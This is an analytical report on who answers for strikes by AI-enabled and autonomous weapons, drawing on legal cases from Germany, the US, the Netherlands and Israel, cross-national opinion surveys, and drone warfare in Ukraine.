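In China, the officials who enforce limits on a weapon are subordinate to the leaders who set them. Chinese courts may not hear suits over acts of state such as national defence, and military courts are part of the armed forces. The National People's Congress can in theory dismiss the chairperson of the Central Military Commission, but it has never done so, and its delegates work under party leadership. The party's discipline inspectors can end an officer's career, but they answer to Xi Jinping.

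Suppliers have little room to set conditions either. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and warned against letting algorithms decide over life and death. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic deserved criticism, but the company was able to refuse publicly, sue the government and win one of its two cases. China's defence law requires enterprises to support national defence and makes anyone who unlawfully refuses a defence obligation legally responsible. A Chinese company that publicly refused to let the PLA use its model in autonomous weapons would take a far greater risk, with no independent court to protect it.

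Russia has more institutions than China that could in principle object. In 1995 its Constitutional Court reviewed President Yeltsin's decrees on the war in Chechnya and largely upheld them. Constitutional amendments in 2020 allowed the president to ask the Federation Council to dismiss the court's judges. In March 2022 parliament made it a crime to spread what the authorities call false information about the armed forces, so a journalist who reported that a Russian drone had selected its own targets could go to prison. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September, so the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about later Russian attacks.

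Outsiders can learn little from China's and Russia's weapons reviews. Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires them to review new weapons. Russia correctly notes that the article does not oblige states to publish the results, and the Lieber Institute finds that China reveals very little about its reviews. Other powers are secretive too, though the Pentagon must report its waivers to Congress.

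Xi and Putin nevertheless have strong reasons of their own to enforce one part of the principle. In June 2023 the mercenary company Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent an armed column towards Moscow. After that, Putin will not readily tolerate weapons under someone else's control. In either country, an officer who released autonomous drones without permission could expect severe punishment, but if the order came from the top, the officer would be more likely to be punished for refusing than for obeying.

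## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken strike

All the governments discussed so far promise that people will remain responsible when a weapon that uses AI kills someone unlawfully or by mistake. Democracies ought to keep this promise better than China or Russia, since they have independent courts, parliaments that can demand documents, and journalists who can publish what they find. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Israel have all had to investigate deadly air strikes. How they handled those cases gives some idea of what would happen if software had picked the target.

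### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fairly answer for a machine's choices. The best-known version of this argument is in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has registered the surrender and has not malfunctioned, but it kills the soldiers anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

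Sparrow's premise is that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he says, it treats its enemies like vermin, and nobody can enforce the laws of war. He considers whether the programmers could bear that responsibility. They are to blame if they were careless, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control, so he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

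The commander accepts a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but fails once a machine really makes its own choices, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. But a machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would matter as much as a human soldier, so there would be little point in risking it in a soldier's place. An army can still hold the commander responsible for everything, but then it may punish officers for events they couldn't control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer.

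This argument relies on a demanding idea of autonomy. A drone that attacks whatever its software labels a tank has no reasons of its own, so on Sparrow's account its commander is responsible, like the artillery officer. But Sparrow also describes a fighter pilot who has seconds to act and relies on a display on which a computer has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves, even though the pilot made the final decision. This problem already exists with decision-support software.

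### Commanders, states and payment without fault

One reply to Sparrow relies on command responsibility. Humanitarian law requires commanders to prevent and punish violations by the people under them. This rule applies poorly to machines because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. The commander's own duty to take precautions is a better basis for responsibility. An officer who releases a drone near a village without asking how often it mistakes farmers for fighters has broken that duty, whatever the drone then does. But an officer who asked, received good test results and released a drone that killed a family may not have broken it.

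Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility for such cases, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That person could hardly complain of unfairness after volunteering. However, a criminal court could not convict on this basis, because guilt normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind.

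States can also answer for their forces, whether or not any individual is to blame. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. But many victims of air strikes have no government willing to sue on their behalf.

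Strict liability would make a state or manufacturer pay without proof of anyone's fault. In a related proposal, Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that states should answer for "war torts", serious violations by autonomous weapons that no individual intended. Strict liability would probably help victims most, because they would not have to prove what a commander believed or how a model worked. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to bear responsibility for the decision to kill.

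### Germany and the Kunduz tankers

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan and got them stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base at Kunduz. Villagers came to siphon off fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, had one informant and infrared video from an aircraft. His staff called the informant at least seven times, and the informant insisted that no civilians were there. Klein declared "troops in contact", although there had been no contact with the enemy, and two American jets arrived. The pilots suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd. Klein refused, and at 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two bombs on his order.

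Nobody has established how many people died. Estimates in the reports cited in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment, abridged in Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, range from 14 to 142 deaths. German prosecutors thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, most of them Taliban, while UN investigators counted 74 dead civilians. Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people as a voluntary gesture.

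In March 2010, federal prosecutors questioned Klein, the sergeant who had assisted him, and two other soldiers from the command post. They had no power to investigate in Afghanistan, but they had the radio recordings and the infrared footage, which the military had secured immediately. They closed the case in April. A conviction under the German war crimes code required Klein to have been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutors believed he had expected none. They added that even several dozen civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. The European judges accepted the investigation in 2021, though they held that Klein should not have taken part in early interviews about his own decision.

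The Bundestag, which had voted for the deployment, judged the strike more harshly. Its committee of inquiry found that Klein had broken some of NATO's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the attack, but it called his decision understandable. The head of the armed forces, a senior defence official and the former defence minister had all resigned in November 2009 over revelations that the government might have withheld evidence of civilian deaths, according to DW's *Airstrike chronology* (2009). The army promoted Klein to general in 2013.

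Relatives of the dead sued for compensation and lost in every court. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that international law gives individuals no claim to damages and that Germany's law on official liability does not cover combat abroad. According to Bundestag Research Services (2016), one of the court's concerns was that Germany might have to pay for its allies' unlawful acts and become a less useful ally.

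The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 18 November 2020* (2020) questioned the second part of that ruling. A violation of basic rights can give rise to compensation, even if it happens abroad. The judges still rejected the relatives' claim, because Klein had exhausted his sources and had no reason to expect civilians. *German Constitutional Court affirms that only States can bring claims for compensation* (Dürr and Talmon, 2021) explains that German courts judge a commander by what he knew or had to know when he gave the order. This is fair to the officer, but it leaves the family of someone killed by an honest mistake without a claim.

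### The United States and the Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They had up to six Reaper drones overhead that morning. The driver, Zemarai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but analysts thought he was preparing another bombing. American forces fired a missile at the car in a residential compound, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

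General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, told reporters on 17 September, "I am fully responsible for this strike" (U.S. Central Command, 2021). But neither he nor anyone else was punished. Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the generals' recommendations for better procedures, which included no disciplinary action.

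Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, and the public received only the U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but the operators did not notice the child. Said called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

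His explanation resembles Sparrow's responsibility gap, although no autonomous machine was involved. Many people made errors, each too small to punish. Eight hours of human attention did not prevent the mistake, so longer checks alone would not make approval reliable.

The Pentagon promised the family a condolence payment, which is neither compensation nor an admission of fault. They were still waiting for it in May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). Drop Site News later found them still unpaid and relying on food stamps.

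American courts offer such families very little recourse. The law that lets people sue the federal government for wrongful harm excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in foreign countries. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to review decisions that they think the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The D.C. Circuit applied this doctrine to reject a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998 (opinions by Griffith, Ginsburg and Kavanaugh, 2010).

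The D.C. Circuit (2017) followed that precedent when relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen asked only for a declaration that the attack was unlawful. The judges dismissed the case even though, at that stage, they had to treat the family's factual allegations as true. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal but strongly criticised the oversight of targeted killing (Jurecic, 2017, *US Court of Appeals for the DC Circuit Dismisses Suit*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Ramstein complaint that failed in Germany in 2025 concerned the same strike.

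The military sometimes disciplines its own members. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, investigators identified sixteen service members, including a general, for possible administrative or disciplinary action. According to U.S. Central Command, they found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because none of the crew or commanders knew the target was a hospital.

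### The Netherlands and Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians according to Just Security, and at least 85 according to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. The Dutch had approved the strike after the Americans advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The Dutch government publicly acknowledged its role only in 2019, after journalists had identified it.

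An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 after more than four years. It found that senior officials had withheld information from parliament or given it incomplete information. Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time of the strike, had assured parliament that the pilot could have aborted the attack if worried about the risks, but the commission found that the pilot had no say in the matter, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

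The commission also depended on the ministry for evidence. Two months after its report, the ministry told parliament that it had found video from a Dutch F-16 that flew over Hawija the morning after the attack, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025). Sorgdrager reopened her inquiry. According to Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, a second commission had to establish what had happened to the footage and why nobody had found it earlier, including how officials had handled her requests for it. Both commissions had finished by late January 2026, more than ten years after the strike.

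In March 2025 the government apologised for the deaths and for misinforming parliament, according to PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*. It had denied liability but agreed, after a vote in parliament, to spend €4 million on compensation for the region. A civil case was still running when the inquiry's report came out, and officials expected the findings to be used in that case, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Aanbieding rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025). The inquiry may therefore do more to help the claimants than to bring consequences for anyone who approved the strike.

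### Israel's 2006 judgment and the twenty-second check

Israel's Supreme Court has set the most demanding rules of the four countries. Two human rights groups challenged the policy of killing suspected militants from the air, and in December 2006 the court held in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The military must examine each case before the attack, and independent investigators must examine it afterwards, subject to review by the court. The military needs well-founded information about the target, must verify it carefully if there is doubt, and may not kill a suspect it could reasonably arrest. In suitable cases the state should compensate innocent people who are harmed.

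American judges consider largely the same questions unfit for a court. But the Israeli rules have had few consequences for individuals. The main test was the killing of the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh in 2002, when a one-ton bomb also killed more than a dozen other people, most of them children. A state-appointed commission questioned those involved and reported in 2011 that the harm had been disproportionate. It blamed faulty intelligence and recommended no prosecutions. Since 2012 a statute has also barred residents of territory that the government declares hostile, including Gaza, from suing the state for damages. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2022.

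The reports about Lavender suggest that the first safeguard, verification, may also have failed. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, although a sample check had found it wrong about one time in ten. Some said they spent their twenty seconds mainly confirming that the target was male. Such a check cannot be the careful verification the court required. The army denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts independently examine every target under international law.

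If the army is right, its analysts should have left records of what they checked. An independent investigator could compare those records with the officers' accounts, but the public has only anonymous testimony and an official denial.

In April 2024, Israeli army drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen, several of them from allied countries. Within days, the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded others on the basis of its own inquiry. The army can act quickly when it wants to, but Palestinian families have rarely received an answer that fast.

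### If software had chosen the target

Klein's defence might have been even stronger if, instead of an informant, he had relied on software that analysed the infrared video and labelled everyone at the tankers a fighter with 94 per cent confidence. He could have said that the army had tested the software, approved it and trained him to use it. Prosecutors would have had to ask whether he had reason to distrust it, and the best evidence would have been test results he might never have seen.

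Intent is even harder to prove when there are many targets. If software proposes a thousand people as targets and is wrong about one in ten, a commander who approves the whole list should expect about a hundred mistakes, but can honestly believe that each target is probably correct. If the law requires proof of intent for each strike, there may be nothing to punish, even though the hundred deaths were predictable. Humanitarian law requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not set a numerical threshold for doubt.

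Software could improve the evidence about a strike. On the *Vincennes*, officers believed that the airliner was descending towards them, but the Aegis system's recordings showed it climbing. A targeting system could record which version of a model ran, what data it used, and how long an officer looked at each proposal. Such a log could settle the argument over whether officers spent only about twenty seconds on each target Lavender proposed. It would be less useful for explaining why a model classified a particular man as a fighter, because even its developers may not know.

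Logs also help only if investigators can get them. The Dutch ministry failed to produce a video for almost a decade, and the Pentagon kept Said's full report secret. With software, governments could also cite a company's trade secrets to refuse disclosure.

The supplier would be difficult to hold liable too. After the *Vincennes* disaster, relatives of the victims sued both the government and the companies that had built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the harm arose from combat. American contractors also have a defence if the government approved a precise design and they disclosed the dangers they knew of. The supplier may also be unable to explain what happened. Anthropic, for instance, cannot see what the Pentagon asks its deployed models.

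### What a named commander adds

Naming a responsible person in advance is still worthwhile. Prosecutors knew from the first day whom to question about Kunduz, and a commander who expects questions has a reason to be careful. But naming someone does not give investigators access to evidence or make an honest mistake an offence. When McKenzie named himself as the person responsible, the family in Kabul gained only an apology from it.

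The person who approves the target may also be the wrong person to hold responsible. An operator who has twenty seconds to review a target proposed by an AI system knows less about the system's errors than the officials who tested it, accepted those errors and decided how many targets each operator should handle. If only the operator is accountable, having a human in the loop can protect those officials from blame. Directive 3000.09 sensibly requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to use "appropriate care", but a breach has consequences only if someone with access to the test results and logs can establish it.

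Parliaments have done more than courts to force the disclosure of such facts, at least in Germany and the Netherlands. In both countries, the political consequences came mainly from misleading parliament about a strike rather than from ordering it. A government that promised accountability for AI weapons could go further by giving outside investigators a legal right to the logs and paying victims without waiting for proof of fault. Neither step would require a person to approve each attack.

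## Public opinion on autonomous weapons and its effect on policy

Governments that promise accountability for military AI often say they want to keep the public's trust. That trust can mean that people approve of a particular weapon, have confidence in the armed forces, or believe someone will answer for a wrongful strike. People can easily have one kind of trust without the others. In 2024 more than 82 per cent of Germans had a positive attitude to the Bundeswehr, according to its research centre, ZMSBw. But *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025), an online survey of 2,003 people for acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, found that only 18 per cent agreed that using AI to control autonomous weapons made sense, and 57 per cent disagreed. Half of the respondents wanted universities to do research useful for defence and only 17 per cent did not, so hostility to the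 military does not explain their answers about weapons.

Pollsters seldom ask whether people expect anyone to be held to account. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) came close to asking this in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, which reports three experiments with Americans. They varied how much the machine did by itself and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. But people can blame an operator without expecting a punishment, and nobody was disciplined for the Kabul strike even though many people blamed someone for it.

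### Opposition that depends on the circumstances

In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons and that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. Campaigners were arguing at the time that the weapons offended the "public conscience" protected by the Martens Clause, and her results seemed to support this argument.

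Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, suspected that this opposition depended on the circumstances. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking for their views. Support for developing the weapons was higher among those told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In another experiment, people were much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

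Carpenter objected to Horowitz's work in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The two scholars were partly measuring different things. Horowitz showed which arguments change people's answers, and a government needs to know that before it buys a weapon. The Martens Clause concerns what people find morally tolerable, and someone may accept a weapon out of fear while thinking it wrong.

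In the broadest survey from those years, the polling company Ipsos questioned 20,505 adults in 28 countries online between November 2020 and January 2021 on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It asked about weapons that, unlike existing drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. On average, 61 per cent opposed their use, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Two thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Only 42 per cent of opponents worried about technical failures, so more reliable machines would not change most opponents' minds.

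India was the only country surveyed where a majority approved of lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* (2021). In the 2018 wave, support was also highest in India, at 50 per cent, followed by Israel at 41 per cent. Opposition in that wave reached 78 per cent in Turkey and 74 per cent in South Korea and Hungary, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019).

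### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Americans are still more likely to support developing autonomous weapons if rivals do so, as Horowitz found. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 39 per cent supported it. If other countries developed them first, 53 per cent would be in favour and 32 per cent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that American defence officials describe the competition with China in similar terms.

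The best international evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), then rated their agreement with several moral statements on a similar scale. The table gives the average answers for two of the uses and one of the statements.

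| Country | AI identifies potential targets for air strikes | An AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |

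The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Software that picks possible targets for air strikes averaged above 4 everywhere. Most governments plan to use AI in this way, but a hurried operator may approve a target without properly checking it. The public therefore puts more pressure on governments to keep a person in the loop than to give that person enough time to check targets.

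Jungherr and colleagues found that people's general view of AI best predicted whether they accepted its military uses. Those who thought AI would benefit society were much more willing to accept them, and people who favoured a strong military were somewhat more willing. Moral opposition to killing by machine made a clear difference only for the fully autonomous system.

The averages probably overstate acceptance a little, because people with strong moral objections were more likely to give no rating across the nine countries. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses. The survey left out Japan and Russia, and it predates July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. According to Cole and Wilkinson, these were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon acting without human involvement.

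### Why the wording changes the answer

The same respondents rejected machines that decide about life and death but gave lukewarm support to a machine that destroys enemy units. These answers are hard to reconcile logically, but the wording of the questions leads people to imagine different things. The moral statement is about killing people, while the description of the weapon mentions a "defence system" and "enemy units", which could be empty vehicles, and does not mention death. German answers show a similar effect, since most people in the acatech survey rejected AI control of "autonomous weapon systems", a phrase that suggests a loss of control.

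Wording can affect answers even within a single poll. In March 2026 Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", and 73 per cent wanted lethal force to require a human operator's approval. But only 57 per cent rejected the idea that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life, and 29 per cent accepted it.

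Part of the gap probably comes from people's tendency to agree with poll statements. Supporters of human control had to agree with the first statement and disagree with the last. "Meaningful human judgment" also sounds sensible to almost anyone, including a commander who would set a drone's limits in advance and then leave it alone. A government could therefore cite the 75 per cent in support of nearly any doctrine now in force. The question about an operator's approval is a better guide to policy, because a weapon either requires that approval or does not.

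The wording of a poll can also hide what people want instead of a ban. On 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult asked 1,976 American adults about military AI (*Flash Survey*, 2026). Of these, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy weapons controlled by AI, but 49 per cent favoured researching them without deployment, and 13 per cent opposed even the research. Many Americans thus seem to want the option of building such weapons in case an enemy does.

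### What a survey in China can show

Chinese responses are harder to interpret. In the 2018 Ipsos wave, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, according to Amnesty International. In 2026 they were among the most accepting in the nine-country survey. Opinion may have changed, but the question was also different, as the newer one described a defence system that destroys enemy units. Chinese citizens also have good reason not to criticise military technology to a stranger. Only 6.6 per cent said they could not assess any of the uses, which could reflect greater familiarity with AI or a feeling that approval was expected.

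Experiments avoid part of this problem. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If fear makes Chinese respondents sound more supportive, it should affect all the randomly assigned groups about equally, so differences between the groups should still reflect what respondents were told. Information about targeting risks changed opinion in a similar way in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Overall support was again highest in China, but political pressure could have distorted that result.

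These surveys can therefore show that Chinese citizens worry about mistakes as people elsewhere do, but not that the leadership has public consent. Chinese voters also have no way to withdraw consent.

### Do people just follow their leaders?

Most people have not studied autonomous weapons, so they might adopt the views of politicians they trust. The Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense* gives an example from war powers. In 2026, under a Republican president, only 32 per cent of Republicans thought the president should seek approval from Congress for military action, down 47 percentage points from Democrat Joe Biden's last year in office.

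The Anthropic dispute produced a similar divide once pollsters named the politicians involved. In the Morning Consult survey, 58 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans said that AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, a gap of 15 points. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters to choose between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Anthropic had the support of 78 per cent of Democrats but 14 per cent of Republicans. The polls differ in sample and wording, but probably not by enough to explain a gap four times as wide.

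Democrats and Republicans agreed on human control itself, with 81 per cent of each wanting a human to make the final decision on lethal force. This agreement may not reflect independent conviction, because politicians had given neither side a reason to think otherwise. The day after the poll, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as DW reported. The agreement would be properly tested only if a president openly argued that machines should kill without human approval.

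Opinion outside the United States fits the theory less well. In 2018 opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest in Turkey, a leading exporter of armed drones. In the nine-country survey, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was among people in the same country. National differences would probably be larger if citizens mainly copied their governments. Leaders seem to influence whom people side with in a dispute more than how uneasy they feel about machines killing people.

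### How opinion could reach a doctrine

Majority opinion has been a poor predictor of government policy. In October 2019 YouGov found that most respondents in ten European countries, including Germany, thought their government should work towards an international ban on autonomous weapons. None of the ten governments was then working for a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019). Germany came to support a binding protocol only in 2024. Ipsos had measured the same 61 per cent opposition worldwide in 2018 and 2021, and such stable opinion cannot explain the timing of Germany's change. The gap between opinion and policy is even clearer in Britain, where the public was the most sceptical of the nine surveyed in 2026 and the government still refuses to negotiate a treaty.

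Organised groups have had more effect than opinion polls. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for a ban by 566 votes to 47, and its negotiators then pressed for the clause that bars the European Defence Fund from financing weapons without meaningful human control. That year thousands of Google employees also protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

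During the Anthropic dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time as users sided with the company, Newsday (2026) reported. That may encourage another supplier to keep its restrictions, but it did not change the Pentagon's terms. Former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation, according to ARI's *New poll three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance* (2026). One of them was an ARI vice president, and ARI published its poll the following week. Three months later a Senate committee approved rules on human judgment, but senators had their own reasons for writing them, and nobody has shown that the polling changed a vote.

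Opinion could also influence policy through recruitment, since Carpenter found the strongest opposition to autonomous weapons among serving troops. There is little sign of this so far, and in Japan the shortage of recruits has instead become a reason for more autonomy.

Ethics committees bring outside views into a ministry more directly, but ministers choose the members. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22 per cent. The military and AI companies each got 14 per cent, and a quarter of respondents did not know. The British ethics panel was hardly independent, since its chair also approved the ministry's riskiest projects.

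### Trust as a reason for limits and for speed

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence gave the danger of "losing public consent" as a reason for its AI policy, which is the clearest official link between public opinion and a rule. The ministry's concern that careless use could lose the public's trust is an argument for testing weapons and assigning responsibility. But it wanted that consent partly so that it could adopt AI faster.

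In NSPM-11, President Trump treats the military as already trusted, and uses that trust to defend the chain of command against companies that want to restrict the use of their software. This conflates confidence in the armed forces with approval of their weapons. In January 2026, 72 per cent of Americans were satisfied with the military's strength, according to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*. A month later, only about a fifth wanted the military to deploy AI-controlled weapons.

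In Germany, the argument for speed relies on the armed forces trusting their own software. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* calls for clear responsibilities and "basic trust" in Germany's own AI systems, so that decisions and innovation do not stall. The foundation is close to the governing Christian Democrats but does not speak for the government. German voters are more cautious, accepting AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker, according to acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026).

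## The argument from strategic advantage

Some advocates of faster adoption think a state should keep as much human control over a weapon as helps it win or deter wars, and no more. They think neither public unease nor a constitution should settle how closely people supervise the weapon.

Proponents argue that software can find a target and aim at it faster than a person can, so the side that waits for approval shoots second. Approval also needs a radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. CSIS calls this link a tether and considers it the critical weakness of today's drones. Armies are also buying so many drones that they will run out of people to fly them. Rivals see the same opportunities and will not hold back out of respect for another country's principles. Proponents conclude that a state that insists on human approval of every attack will lose to one that does not, and that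 the defeat will also end its rules on human control.

The argument also has a moral side, because soldiers don't have to risk their lives on tasks that machines take over near the front. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two. Avoiding such danger is a good reason to use uncrewed aircraft, but a human can still operate them from somewhere safer.

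### A swarm of one thousand

According to CSIS, a strike with one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. An army that sent a thousand such drones against an armoured division at once, each with a full crew, would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, roughly the strength of a brigade. With 100 crews, or 300 to 600 people, it could make the same number of strikes in a day if each crew made ten, but the division would then face at most a hundred drones at a time.

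Most of these people fly or prepare the drones and do not approve attacks. Suppose the drones could navigate and find vehicles by themselves, and each sent a picture to a reviewer for approval before attacking. If all thousand found a target within the same ten minutes and each check took one minute, 100 reviewers could check them all. If the drones arrived steadily over three hours, six reviewers working without breaks would be enough. Automatic flight therefore solves most of the manpower problem and still leaves a person to approve each attack.

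Adding reviewers helps only if the images reach them. When jamming blocks the images, the commander has to call off the attack or rely on limits set before launch. The case for removing human approval therefore depends much more on jamming than on the number of attacks to review.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Few of these drones choose their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that the two armies have used machine vision at scale only for the end of an attack, when a drone locks on to a target that an operator has chosen. Such a drone can still hit its target if jamming cuts its link to the operator during the final approach.

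Air defence is more automated. In June 2026 Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* described a system that automates nearly all of the process of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator still selects the target and authorises the attack.

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying of such a drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." The ten reportedly hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, which operators learned only by sending other drones to look. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's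 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), so the account depends on Kokhanovskyy, who builds such systems. Even if it is accurate, it proves little about military value, because there is no comparison with ten piloted drones. Ukraine has since tested target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths.

The best-documented use of full autonomy is the Russian attack of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that the drone had a camera but no antenna, and that none of the roughly six drones in its group had transmitted a radio signal. The drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale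 markets. The computer held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The findings come from Ukrainian officials, but reporters saw and photographed the modules in two similar drones.

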